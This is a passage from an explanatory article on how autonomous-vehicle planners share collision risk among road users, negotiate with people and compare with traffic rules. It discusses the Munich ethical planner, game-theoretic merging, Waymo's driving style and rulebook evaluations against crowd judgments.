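The chance of a collision is 50 in a million whether the car moves out or stays close to the cyclist, so a planner that only counted collisions would rate both options equally. Moving out lowers the total risk, but the oncoming driver, who gains nothing from the manoeuvre, faces three and a half times as much risk. A planner that protected only its own passenger would stay close to the cyclist.

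Speed has a similar effect. Passing at 15 km/h instead of 30 would make a collision with the cyclist much milder. But to gain 20 metres on a cyclist riding at 5 km/h, the car would need about 7 seconds instead of 3, which leaves more time for an oncoming car to arrive.

### Duties as constraints, outcomes as costs

Thornton, Gerdes and colleagues had already connected this kind of choice to moral philosophy in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into Automated Vehicle Control* (2017). They drew on deontology, which judges an act by whether it respects duties, and consequentialism, which judges it by its outcomes. An optimisation such as MPC represents duties as constraints and outcomes as costs.

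In the example above, a duty to leave cyclists 1.5 metres would be a constraint, so the planner would discard the closer pass however much it reduced the risk to the oncoming driver. A preference for less total risk would be a cost, which the planner could trade against delay. An engineer who chooses between a constraint and a cost is therefore also deciding whether anything may outweigh the consideration.

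The mapping does not determine which considerations are duties. A duty never to endanger anyone would prevent the car from driving at all, as the top rule in a strict ranking can, so a workable duty has to allow some risk.

### The Munich planner

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) combined a limit on risk with penalties based on how the remaining risk is shared. The work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, and their university, TUM (2023), announced it as the first ethical algorithm to distribute risk fairly instead of making either-or choices.

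The planner generates many candidate trajectories and estimates the risk each would impose on every road user it detects. A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path, with a bell-shaped distribution of uncertainty around it. The collision probability is the share of that distribution that the car's body would overlap.

To estimate harm, the planner first calculates how sharply a collision would change each party's velocity:

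$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}\, v_{\text{rel}}$$

Here $m$ is mass and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is how fast the two parties are moving relative to each other, which depends on their speeds and on the angle at which they meet. If a 1,500 kg car at 30 km/h hits a cyclist who is riding at 5 km/h in the same direction and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's velocity changes by 23.6 km/h and the car's by 1.4 km/h. The planner then converts this change into harm:

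$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. $H$ is the probability of an injury that doctors would class as serious or worse, and $c_{\text{area}}$ adjusts for which part of a vehicle takes the impact. The researchers deliberately left age and gender out of the model, which also has no information about how many people are in a vehicle.

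Each trajectory gets one risk value per road user, which is the highest value at any moment along it. Adding up the values from every moment would count the same possible collision many times.

### Four principles in one cost

The planner then scores how a trajectory shares risk, using four principles. Three of them add to the cost. Applied to the overtaking example, with risks again in millionths, they give:

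| Principle | What the cost term measures | 1 m | 1.5 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total risk | Average risk per person | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Equality | Average gap between two people's risks | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| Worst-off person | Greatest possible harm, raised to a power $\gamma$ | $0.4^\gamma$ | $0.4^\gamma$ |

Total risk and equality both favour moving out. The worst-off principle favours neither option, because it depends only on how bad an injury could be, not on its probability. As long as hitting the cyclist remains possible, the car can lower this term only by slowing down. The power $\gamma$, which is at least 1, shrinks the term because possible harms are otherwise far larger than risks.

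Geisslinger constructed cases in which each principle, used alone, would lead to a bad choice. A vehicle minimising total risk would expose one person to a 50% chance of the greatest harm rather than expose two people to a 50% chance each of harm of 0.6. A vehicle following the equality principle would choose certain, greatest harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them, because the first option treats both alike. A vehicle following the worst-off principle would choose certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 over a 50% chance of the greatest harm to each person, although the certain harms carry a higher total risk.

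The fourth principle, responsibility, gives less weight to the risk of people who caused the danger. The planner works out the area each road user could physically and legally reach. If a collision would happen outside the area a cyclist could legally reach, the planner treats the cyclist as partly responsible and assigns a responsibility value $r_i$ between 0 and 1. It also gives drivers a small value whatever they do, because heavy vehicles bring more danger into traffic.

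This term needs careful scaling. As the 2022 paper describes it, the planner averages everyone's risk over the $n$ people present but subtracts the full amount $r_i R_i$ for a responsible person. With three people present, anyone with a value above one third would then count negatively, and this part of the cost would fall as their danger rose. Geisslinger later divided the subtraction by $n$ as well, so the two parts together become

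$$\frac{w_B}{n}\sum_i (1 - r_i) R_i$$

where $w_B$ is the weight on total risk. No one's risk can now count below zero. There remains a moral difficulty, which Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge: a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or may be fleeing an attacker, and the software can't tell which. They left responsibility out of their tests because the simulated traffic did not react to the car.

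### A ceiling on risk

If at least one trajectory stays below a maximum acceptable risk, $R_{\max}$, the planner discards every trajectory that exceeds it before comparing costs. If none does, the planner ignores progress and comfort and minimises only the risk cost. Risk below $R_{\max}$ still counts in the cost, unlike in Wongpiromsarn's rulebooks.

Geisslinger demonstrated the risk ceiling in a simulation of a car behind a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming truck traffic. Without a ceiling, the car overtook because the penalty for driving well below its target speed outweighed the risk. With $R_{\max}$ set at one in ten million, it stayed behind. The planner planned 2 seconds ahead. With only 1 second, it could not properly assess the danger of overtaking and might start a manoeuvre whose risk it had not predicted.

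The ceiling replaces a rule about overtaking with a numerical limit on risk, whose value Geisslinger and colleagues leave to public debate. That limit means little without the model that estimates the risk. Their model accounts for uncertainty about where other road users will go but not for errors in detecting them, so the actual risk could be much higher than a calculated risk of one in ten million.

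### Weights from 247 people

To choose weights for the first three principles, Geisslinger ran an online survey with nine abstract questions. One asked participants to choose between two outcomes for two people. In the first, one person had an 80% chance of harm of 0.6 and the other was safe. In the second, the first person had a 70% chance of harm of 0.4, and the other had a 20% chance of the maximum harm of 1. Total risk is 0.48 in both, so participants had to choose between sharing the risk more equally and avoiding the most severe harm.

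After removing people who answered any question in under two seconds, he had 247 participants. Their average weights were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst-off person and 11.7% for equality. Some combination of the three principles fitted all nine answers for 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% for random answers. But most participants were men in their twenties, and most were German. They also disagreed widely, especially about how much weight to give the worst-off person.

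Another difference between the survey and the planner is that the planner raises the worst harm to the power $\gamma$, whereas the survey's calculations used it unchanged. The influence of the worst-harm principle on the road therefore depends on the value an engineer sets for $\gamma$ as well as on the survey answers.

### What the simulations showed

Geisslinger tested the planner with these weights on 2,000 CommonRoad scenes. The table shows the total harm from all the simulated accidents. The selfish planner minimised only the risk to its own car, and the baseline's objective function did not include risk. The people outside the car include vulnerable road users.

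| Planner | Own car | People outside | Vulnerable road users | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Combined principles | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off person only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Most of the improvement came from counting risk at all. Even the selfish planner nearly halved total harm, partly because avoiding a collision to protect the car also protects the other party. The combined planner did less than half as much harm to vulnerable road users as the selfish one, while harm to its own car rose by about 6%.

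However, the ethical planner hardly differed from one that minimised only total risk. Adding the principles of equality and concern for the worst-off person reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 0.08 and raised total harm by 0.31. Both differences are small, and the scenes produced too few accidents to put much trust in them. In the original tests by Geisslinger and colleagues, which weighted the principles equally, harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners.

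Adding a risk ceiling of one in 100,000 cut the combined planner's total from 15.21 to 12.00, a larger difference than that between any two of the better-performing planners. A stricter ceiling of one in a million raised the total to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this increase to the scripted traffic, which doesn't react to the car and can hit it when it slows down. Many of the scenes were also deliberately dangerous, so the totals don't predict injuries on real roads.

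### The dispute over the principles

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in the same journal, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they argued that the Munich team took some principles out of context and that these principles could directly conflict in some situations.

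The philosopher John Rawls proposed the worst-off principle for the basic institutions of a society, where it concerns people's prospects over a whole life. In a car's planner, it instead means avoiding the gravest conceivable injury, however unlikely. A planner that used only this principle caused almost as much harm as one that ignored risk.

Geisslinger defends the selection more fully in his dissertation, submitted in October 2023. He collected ten principles from the literature and kept those that fitted existing law and ethical guidelines and that he could write as a formula. He rejected egoism and altruism because both depend on knowing which person you are, whereas Rawls asks people to choose without knowing their own position. He rejected random choice because the car might then not choose the trajectory that looked best. He ruled out asking everyone's consent to each decision because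 the planner decides ten times a second. He combines the principles because they conflict, and he doesn't claim that the list is complete.

This justifies the choice of principles better than it justifies their weights. Any trade-off involves conflict between principles, so the conflict is not a flaw in itself, but it means that the weights determine the outcome in hard cases. The only justification for the weights is an average over a small and unrepresentative group, and Geisslinger himself says that such an average is a compromise, not a consensus. A weighted sum also has the general problems of fixed weights.

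A later paper, *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025), assigns weights to the people affected instead of to abstract principles, and adds a term that discourages leaving anyone out.

### Risk from the other person's position

Researchers have also asked whose estimate of the risk the planner should use. An automated car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may correctly calculate that it has enough room. The other driver, who did not see it coming, faces more uncertainty and may react badly.

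Tolksdorf and colleagues built an MPC planner that can switch between three versions of risk. The egoistic version uses the car's uncertainty about other road users, while the altruistic version estimates their uncertainty about the car. The collective version averages the two scores, which amounts to adding up everyone's risk, similar to the Munich total-risk principle.

The Munich planner's harm model distinguishes a cyclist from a driver, so the criticism that the planner accounts for none of the differences between road users' risks is too strong. However, the planner does estimate every collision probability from the car's own point of view.

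The tests covered 683 CommonRoad scenes: 547 at T-junctions, 71 at merges and 65 recorded on a US highway. Because nobody has a good model of how well other drivers can predict an automated car, the researchers set that uncertainty by hand at low, moderate or high. They ran each scene seven times, once with the egoistic planner and three times with each of the other two.

Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner lowered every other road user's risk score by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised its own car's by 7.5% to 8.7%. It gave up little progress, as both planners covered about 52 metres on average at the T-junctions, while the altruistic planner covered between 46 and 51. The altruistic planner also had the highest overall risk, because it put its own car in considerable danger without making other road users consistently much safer.

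The collective planner adjusted its behaviour to how well other drivers could predict its path. In one merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when they could predict it well, and otherwise slowed down and took a larger gap behind them. A fixed clearance rule would require the same minimum gap in both cases.

These figures are risk scores, not injury counts, and the collective planner did well on the quantity it was built to minimise. The other vehicles followed scripts and never reacted. Tolksdorf and colleagues also found that the prediction network they reused from the Munich team often produced physically impossible and overconfident predictions, so they replaced those predictions with a simpler model's. This problem also matters for the earlier results, because a planner can't share risk fairly if its probabilities are wrong.

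### How people would share the risk

In December 2021, Krügel and Uhl asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany what lane position a self-driving car should take between two other road users. Each participant saw one scene and could move the car left or right in 99 steps. Participants read in the instructions that a collision was very unlikely, became more likely as the car got closer to someone, and would kill everyone involved. The middle position minimised the overall chance of a collision.

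Participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, by about two steps for each extra passenger, rather than simply choosing the middle. They did much the same when they imagined sitting in the self-driving car, even though leaving the middle raised their own risk. In a follow-up with 108 of the participants, 92% correctly said that the middle was safest for the self-driving car, so few had misunderstood.

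This willingness to accept risk contrasts with findings from studies of unavoidable crashes. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* found that people's choices depended strongly on whether they imagined themselves as a passenger or a pedestrian. de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, found that most people would program a car to save five pedestrians over its driver, but that the perceived risk of injury affected this choice. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people who would refuse certain death for others will still accept a small chance of it. They also want to repeat the experiment with participants losing money if their car crashes, because survey participants lose nothing by choosing generously.

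The collective planner comes close to these answers in accepting some extra risk to its own passengers. The Munich planner departs from them on passenger numbers, since its harm model treats a car with five people like a car with one. Connected vehicles could share how many people they carry, but using this information may conflict with German ethical guidelines. According to Geisslinger, a car may be programmed to minimise casualties at least if this lowers everyone's risk to the same extent. But steering away from a full car towards a driver travelling alone raises that driver's risk.

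The comparison is harder for cyclists. Participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The Munich harm model gives cyclists extra protection because they are easier to injure, but every collision in the survey was fatal, so this difference did not apply. Participants also could not slow down or wait, so their answers don't show how much risk they would accept to avoid spending 12 minutes behind a bicycle.

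## Predicting and negotiating with other people

In the simulations that compared ways of sharing risk, the other vehicles followed scripts, whereas real people react to what the car does. A driver who sees a car edging towards a gap may widen the gap or close it, depending partly on what they expect the car to do next. This makes social expectations harder to formalise than a speed limit. A cost function can measure how close a trajectory comes to a cyclist, but whether the trajectory is considerate or pushy also depends on how the cyclist has to respond.

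Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, distinguish two kinds of expectation that people often confuse: empirical expectations about what other road users will do, and normative expectations about what they ought to do. Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* (2025), which summarises the same work, gives the example of drunk driving. People expect some drivers to be drunk but believe every driver ought to be sober. A planner needs both kinds of expectation so that it can predict how drunk drivers will behave without copying them.

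Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, most of whom work at Waymo, listed the qualities that earlier studies attribute to good drivers. These include both "courteous" and "assertive", which can require opposite behaviour at a merge. They found no consensus on which qualities are best, because the answer changes with the circumstances.

How courteously people drive may vary from place to place. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) inferred driving styles from recordings of drivers entering roundabouts past a yield sign. Courtesy accounted for 31% of the behaviour in the United States and 14% in Germany. The study compared only one site in each country, so the difference may come from the roundabouts themselves.

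### The freezing problem

A planner that ignores its effect on people can fail to find a safe path. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) analyses this "freezing robot problem". The planner first predicts each person's path separately, with uncertainty that grows the further ahead it predicts. It then searches for a trajectory that avoids everywhere those people might be. In a crowd, these areas soon cover all the available space, so the robot stops or makes a long and sometimes dangerous detour.

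Better prediction seems the obvious remedy, but Trautman showed that even perfect prediction isn't enough. The planner looks for the robot trajectory $f_R$ with the lowest expected cost:

$$J(f_R) = \int c(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n)\; p(f_1, \dots, f_n \mid z)\; df$$

Here $f_1, \dots, f_n$ are the paths of the $n$ people, $z$ is the robot's observations, and $c$ penalises long routes and collisions. The probability $p$ does not depend on $f_R$, so the formula treats people as walking the same way whatever the robot does. With perfect prediction, $p$ puts all its weight on one set of paths. Each additional person then takes up more of the floor, and the penalty for the best remaining route rises.

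Suppose two people walking 0.8 metres apart approach a robot that needs 1.2 metres to pass between them. If the robot plans as though their paths are fixed, it won't find a way through, although each person would probably step 20 centimetres aside.

The same thing can happen to a car on a slip road. Suppose it is merging into a line of cars travelling at 14 m/s with 30 metres between them, and its designers require a safe distance of 25 metres in front and behind. A 4.5-metre car then needs a gap of 54.5 metres. If the planner assumes that everyone will hold their speed, no gap will be long enough, and the car will stop at the end of the slip road. But if one driver slowed by 2 m/s, the gap ahead would be long enough after about 12 seconds.

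Stopping isn't always safe either. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes contacts with cyclists or pedestrians, some simulated, in which the Waymo vehicle had just slowed and stopped in a way the other person may not have expected.

### Expecting others to adjust

Trautman considered one approach in which a robot's planner predicts how everyone would respond to each trajectory, assuming they will give way. The planner would find a path through any crowd, but Trautman warned that the robot would be obnoxious and potentially dangerous.

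The alternative is joint prediction, which treats the robot as one more member of the crowd:

$$p(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\psi(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n) \prod_i p(f_i \mid z_i)$$

The product contains a separate prediction for each person and for the robot. The factor $\psi$ makes a combination of paths unlikely if any two of them come close at the same moment, and $Z$ rescales the result so the probabilities add up to 1. A combination in which everyone moves over slightly remains likely, and the robot follows its own part of the most likely combination. If somebody doesn't move over, new observations gradually outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around them.

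Trautman's thesis reports 488 runs of a robot through a busy dining hall at Caltech. At densities near one person per square metre, the best joint planner performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A car has less room for error than a slow indoor robot, so the result is better evidence for modelling cooperation than for any particular level of safety.

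Joint prediction also depends on a realistic model of how people adjust. In *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2024), every planner tested had at least one collision in simulation. The proposed planner's collisions fell almost to zero when the simulated pedestrians followed the same model it used to predict them. The branching planners that Zheng and colleagues review offer some protection against a wrong prediction because they keep a plan ready for each response.

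### A merge as a game

Game-theoretic planning models the other driver as someone who also makes choices. Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020), in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, describe a car that has to change lanes because a fire engine is parked ahead, with a second car alongside in the next lane. Suppose each driver gets 1 point for going first, 0 for letting the other go first, and −1 if they clash or both hold back. The last column shows how long the cars took in Geary and colleagues' simulation, where a failed attempt counted as 10 seconds:

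| Car 1 | Car 2 | Points (car 1, car 2) | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves in ahead | Yields | 1, 0 | 6.25 s |
| Drops in behind | Continues | 0, 1 | 4.87 s |
| Moves in ahead | Continues | −1, −1 | 9.89 s |
| Drops in behind | Yields | −1, −1 | 10.0 s |

The first two rows are Nash equilibria, meaning neither driver would gain by changing course alone. The points don't determine which of the two should happen.

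Many planners model the interaction as a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. The automated vehicle chooses first, assuming that the human will see its choice and make the best response. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) uses this assumption to avoid an endless regress in which each side reasons about the other's reasoning. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) makes the model more realistic by letting the human respond imperfectly.

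On the road, however, nobody assigns the roles. If both cars in Geary and colleagues' example assume that they lead, car 1 moves in and car 2 doesn't yield. In simulation, they almost always failed to complete the manoeuvre safely. If both assume that they follow, each waits for the other.

Making the cars more considerate doesn't necessarily help. Geary and colleagues describe a driver's altruism with a number $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1:

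$$r_i^* = (1-\alpha_i)\,r_i + \alpha_i\,r_j$$

The driver's own points are $r_i$ and the other driver's are $r_j$. With the points in the table, a driver prefers to go first if their $\alpha$ is below 0.5 and to let the other go if it is above 0.5. Two drivers at 0.4 would therefore both want to go first, and two at 0.6 would both want to wait. Geary and colleagues propose a version in which each driver also takes the other's altruism into account. It produced fewer conflicts and explained human participants' choices better than earlier models.

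People often settle who goes first by signalling. Waymo (2024) describes icons on its cars' roof domes that show pedestrians the car is yielding. A car's movement is also a signal, and its planner can make that signal confusing. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) reports a merging experiment in which one participant complained that the automated car "didn't know what he wanted to do" and another mentioned abrupt changes of speed. A planner that keeps revising its estimate of the other driver may make the car look indecisive.

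A successful negotiation can still be unfair. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) simulates a car that speeds up to merge ahead of an aggressive driver. That driver accelerates to refuse, so the car merges ahead of a more conservative driver further back. This works well as traffic management, but the conservative driver has to give way because the aggressive one refused. A fleet that merged this way would routinely take space from the drivers most willing to yield.

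### Cars that always give way

If a car is sure to yield, other people have a reason to go first. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies this to pedestrian crossings. In The Register's (2016) summary of the argument, people hesitate to step in front of human drivers, who might run them over, but they will learn that automated vehicles yield to them.

Suppose a pedestrian would have to wait 5 seconds for a car to pass, and would give up a million seconds to avoid being hit. Stepping out is then worthwhile if the chance that the car won't stop is below 5 in a million, or one in 200,000. The pedestrian can't be that confident about a human driver, who may be looking at a phone. But if an automated car always stops, stepping out is always the better choice, and the passengers have to wait.

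*The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, reports that Millard-Ball extended the argument to cyclists, who could take the whole lane if they knew that cars would not hit them. The Delft car could not then pass them within its own lane, so it would have to cross the line or wait.

Whether this is exploitation depends on who ought to have priority. Pedestrians often have legal priority at crossings, though human drivers may not give way. Millard-Ball thought that cautious cars might encourage a shift towards neighbourhoods designed around walking. The passengers' delay is a stronger objection where pedestrians step out against the rules. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) modelled contests for priority and found that pedestrians and cyclists would tend to win every one once automated vehicles were the majority,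 but that a large enough fine made yielding their best choice. Such fines would require the police to enforce the rules against pedestrians, mainly for the benefit of people in cars.

Other researchers want cars to discourage people from taking advantage of them. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) proposes that cars respond to bullying drivers so that the drivers gain nothing by it, and reports that this worked in an experiment with people. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a vehicle that does not always yield to pedestrians. As the two approach each other, the software repeatedly chooses between full and half speed. It becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer, but always keeps some chance of not yielding, which acts as a credible threat.

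In one trial, 27 people each crossed in front of a small self-driving vehicle 20 times. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, participants had to take small steps, and a safety operator on board could cut the power. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested moments and the vehicle 43%. This split is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close.

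The participants' behaviour best fitted a model in which a collision was only as bad as losing 3 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people expected the operator to intervene, or were avoiding mild discomfort more than a collision. The operator had to stop the vehicle three times, and all the participants involved said they had been deliberately testing the operator. So even in this short trial, some people took advantage of a guaranteed stop.

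Threatening pedestrians with a collision at full speed would be hard to justify. Suppose a fleet had a million such encounters a day and failed to yield in one of every 200,000, just enough to make the pedestrian in the earlier example hesitate. If pedestrians stepped out half the time, the fleet would hit two or three people a day. Soni and Fox point to a milder possibility, in which the vehicle comes uncomfortably close without touching anyone. Even then, the operator would be frightening pedestrians, who never agreed to take part, to save its passengers a few seconds.

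### What a few seconds leave out

Negotiations can last longer than the period a car plans for. Geary and colleagues' simulated cars planned 4 seconds ahead, and the cyclist example assumed 8 seconds. Suppose the solid line on the cyclist's road ended 200 metres ahead. At 5 km/h, the car would get there in 2 minutes and 24 seconds and could then pass legally. But an 8-second plan covers only 11 metres, so for most of that time the plan wouldn't include the legal pass. If the penalty for crossing the line were small, the car might cross illegally 20 metres before the line ended, to save 14 seconds.

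A short planning horizon also leaves out most of the queue that forms behind the car. If 300 vehicles an hour were travelling in the car's direction, another would join the queue about every 13 seconds, so an eight-second plan would include at most one of them. After the car had followed the cyclist for a kilometre, more than 50 cars would be queuing. If the road then cleared normally, their drivers' delays would total about five hours.

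Planners can fail to account for people's past behaviour as well as their future behaviour. Soni and Fox's controller uses only the current positions, so it treats a pedestrian who has already let three cars pass like one who has just arrived.

Extending the plan to several minutes would not solve this, because nobody can predict individual road users that far ahead and planning would take more computation. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* combines a simplified long-horizon game with a detailed short-horizon one. Designers can also add an estimate of what happens after the plan ends, such as the remaining delay or the distance to the next legal place to pass.

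Zheng and colleagues note that a vehicle has to remain safe indefinitely, but its planner checks only a limited period. A plan could end with the car in the oncoming lane beside the cyclist, safe in the eighth second but unable to avoid a collision in the ninth. Designers can prevent this by requiring every plan to end in a state from which the car can stay safe. No comparable test exists for whether a plan will delay and irritate the drivers behind.

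### How assertive the fleets are

Early complaints about robotaxis often concerned vehicles that stopped and blocked traffic. Fortune (2023) reported that San Francisco had sent protest letters to the state regulator as Waymo and its then rival Cruise sought to expand. By June 2025, Waymo's cars were driving differently. SFist (2025) described them starting to roll before a pedestrian had fully cleared the crossing, as most human drivers do, though this is technically against the rules.

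Waymo confirmed that the change was deliberate. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, said in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick called this necessary for expanding in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

Ludwick also gave an example involving a double yellow line. A driver should not cross the line but should not obstruct traffic either, so a human stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would go around it. Waymo's cars now do the same, so their software can permit such a crossing, at least for a stationary obstacle. The example does not show what a Waymo would do behind a slow-moving cyclist.

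Passengers and pedestrians can experience the same change differently. One regular passenger told Bindley that she now takes Waymos downtown, where she used to find them too hesitant, though some of their passes feel very close. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, said he was "taken off guard" when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed its front. Another resident disliked being stuck behind a car that stops fully on an empty street, but did not entirely trust a Waymo to judge when a rolling stop was safe. Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully.

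These are anecdotes, and Waymo has not published how it sets assertiveness or how often its cars make close passes. The company reports 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. This is strong evidence about its overall safety, but the figure excludes near misses and pools years of driving, so it can't show the effect of the newer driving style. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, and problems that city agencies and regulators were still struggling to address.

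California's rules limit how assertively automated vehicles can drive. The version that Fraade-Blanar and colleagues quote requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles are designed to comply with traffic law except when necessary to enhance someone's safety. Going around a stopped truck might qualify if waiting there were dangerous, but not if it only saved time.

Waymo's framework for good driving, Drivership, includes customs and courtesy as well as safety, but the benchmarks the company has described in most detail concern crashes. Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a model of a careful and competent human driver that it uses to assess how well its cars avoid collisions. Such models are hard to get right. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite a test of two others, both from a United Nations regulation, in which one reacted later than real drivers and the other earlier.

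ReD is based on the idea that people generally drive to minimise surprise. Courtesy could be measured in a similar way, by how much a manoeuvre surprises the people around the car. The Waymo that accelerated behind Schreiber would have scored badly on this measure, even though it didn't touch him.

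## How often fixed rules and people disagree

Drivers who exceed the speed limit may not think speeding is good driving, and they may accept it from other people but not from a machine. A rule can therefore match what people judge acceptable and still conflict with how they drive, or with what they want from an automated vehicle. Researchers have plenty of data on how people drive and a growing amount on which manoeuvres people approve of, but very little on what people want from automated vehicles.

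### What drivers do

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) measured how closely US drivers keep to two rules, using more than 100,000 20-second recordings from six cities in Waymo's public motion data. The score for following distance is the driver's actual gap divided by the three-second gap that US drivers are advised to leave, with a maximum of 1. At 14 m/s the advised gap is 42 metres, so a driver who leaves 28 metres scores 0.67.

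More than half of the drivers scored 1, and almost 80% scored at least 0.75. These figures somewhat overstate how well drivers did, because a driver with an empty road ahead also scores 1. After the researchers excluded vehicles travelling at less than 80% of the speed limit, drivers kept to the limit more than 60% of the time. Hardly any exceeded it by more than a third.

A checker that enforced both rules strictly would therefore flag a large share of ordinary driving, mostly for small deviations. The recordings don't show whether anyone minded these deviations.

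### Which trajectory people prefer

A more direct test is to show people two trajectories for the same scene and ask which is better. Reasonable Crowd, a 2021 dataset by Helou and colleagues, contains such choices for 92 scenes, each with several feasible trajectories. For one pair, eight annotators chose the first trajectory and two chose the second.

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, compared these choices with a rulebook, a set of rules with an order of priority. To combine the votes, they used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each trajectory a strength $s$ such that

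$$P(\text{people prefer } a \text{ to } b) = \frac{s_a}{s_a + s_b}$$

A vote of eight to two for $a$ over $b$ would, on its own, make $a$ four times as strong, but the strengths in the model also depend on how each trajectory did against the others in its scene. The rulebook agrees with the crowd on a pair if it ranks the stronger trajectory higher.

The full rulebook has 19 rules in seven groups, and the test used five of the groups. In order of priority, these covered immediate danger, staying on the correct part of the road, extra safety margins, being predictable to others, and precautions against dangers that might arise later. Chang and colleagues left out progress and passenger comfort because of limitations in the dataset, so the result does not show how people weigh a long delay against crossing a solid line.

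| What was compared with the crowd | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| One rulebook for every scene | 80.9% |
| The same rulebook with tuned thresholds | 81.8% |
| A random forest trained on the votes | 82.3% |
| A typical individual annotator | about 84% |
| The best order of priority for each scene | 86.0% |

The general rulebook disagreed with the crowd only slightly more often than a typical annotator did. This is a good result, since its designers wrote it without using these votes and guessing would match the crowd only 50% of the time. But the overall rate doesn't distinguish between close calls, where an individual will often disagree with the majority, and pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, where a rulebook may still go wrong.

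For the last row, Chang and colleagues kept immediate danger at the top and looked for the best order of the other four groups in each scene. They could check all 24 possible orders. They appear to have chosen each order using the same votes they scored it on, so 86% is a best case, and no reordering of these groups would fix the remaining 14%. Those disagreements must come from how the rules measure violations, considerations the rules omit, keeping danger fixed at the top, or noise in the votes.

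In one scene, several pedestrians come close to the car. The general rulebook ranked clearance above predictability, so it favoured evasive manoeuvres such as changing lanes. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course. According to Chang and colleagues, people saw no reason for the car to move abruptly because the pedestrians were responsible for closing the gap. Ranking predictability above clearance fixes this scene, but would be a poor choice where the car had caused the danger. A better rule would need to record who reduced the distance, which the clearance rules do not.

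The wording of a single rule also changes the result. The rulebook required the car's whole body to be on the correct side of the road. When Chang and colleagues required only its centre to be there, agreement fell from 81.0% to 79.0%, and the rulebook's preference changed in 69 pairs. They also changed how the software decides whether a nearby vehicle is in front or to one side. This altered 23 preferences but changed which rule decided the comparison 251 times. An investigator who asked why a car had chosen a trajectory could therefore get a different explanation for the same choice, depending on a definition that hardly affects the car's behaviour.

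### Searching for violations

Chang and colleagues also used the rulebook to test two simulated driving agents. One was a simple rule-based planner that follows a given path, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning. The tests covered 200 ordinary scenes and 27 near-accidents reconstructed from Californian collision reports. The software ran 30 variations of each scene, using earlier results to search for worse ones, a technique called falsification.

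They measured severity by adding up the weights of the broken rules. Each rule has a weight of $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules ranked below it, so in a strict ranking, breaking one rule counts for more than breaking all the rules below it combined. They scaled the total so that breaking every rule scores 1.

| Scenes | Runs with a violation, rule-based | Runs with a violation, learned | Average severity, rule-based | Average severity, learned |
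| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, vehicles only | 76.6% | 96.9% | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Ordinary, with a pedestrian | 86.4% | 97.7% | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.470 | 0.252 |
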